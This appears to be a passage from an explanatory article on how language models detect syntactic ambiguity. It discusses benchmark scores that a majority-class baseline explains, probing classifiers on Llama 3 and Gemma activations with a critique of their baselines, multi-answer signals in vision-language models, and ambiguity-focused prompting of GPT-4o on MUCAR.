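Gemma scored highest only because it classified almost every sentence as ambiguous. Since 556 of the 1,097 sentences were labeled ambiguous, a program that always gave that answer would score 50.7%. The labels are also debatable. The sentence about the book still has two grammatical structures, so a model that calls it ambiguous is right in the linguistic sense but wrong according to the answer key.

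Some errors cannot be explained this way. Of the models asked for the readings of 120 sentences, only Qwen and Llama gave accurate ones, and only for the original sentences and those with synonyms. One model interpreted a sentence as "A mug witnessed a woman using a telescope".

Karamolegkou and colleagues then looked for the missing information inside Llama 3 and Gemma. They trained a simple classifier on the models' activations for 142 variants of the telescope sentence. From the fifth layer on, the classifier could use activations at the last noun to tell ambiguous sentences from unambiguous ones with at least 90% accuracy. By contrast, *Sentence Ambiguity, Grammaticality and Complexity Probes* (2022) found ambiguity only weakly represented in older models such as BERT and GPT-2.

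However, the classifier may have learned something simpler than ambiguity. All 142 sentences are versions of one original, and a version is ambiguous mostly because its last noun names something to see with. A classifier that recognized binoculars and cameras would do well without information about sentence structure. The actual classifier also reached 60–70% at the first noun and the verb, which these models process before the last noun, so 50% is too low a baseline. A better check would be to train the classifier on versions of the telescope sentence and test it on "She repaired the watch with the small dial".

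Vision-language models show a similar gap when answering questions about pictures. *Looking Beyond the One* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2026) found that the models' internal signals indicate when a question has several valid answers, but the models often give only one. The researchers used these signals to decide when a model should give more than one answer, which produced additional valid answers without excessive hallucination.

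Prompting a model to look for the ambiguity can also help. On MUCAR, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o identify what was ambiguous, collect evidence from the text and picture, and then answer. The share of question sets it got entirely right rose from 32.4% to 44.9%. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning lowered that share to 28.6%, so the gain did not come just from more reasoning.
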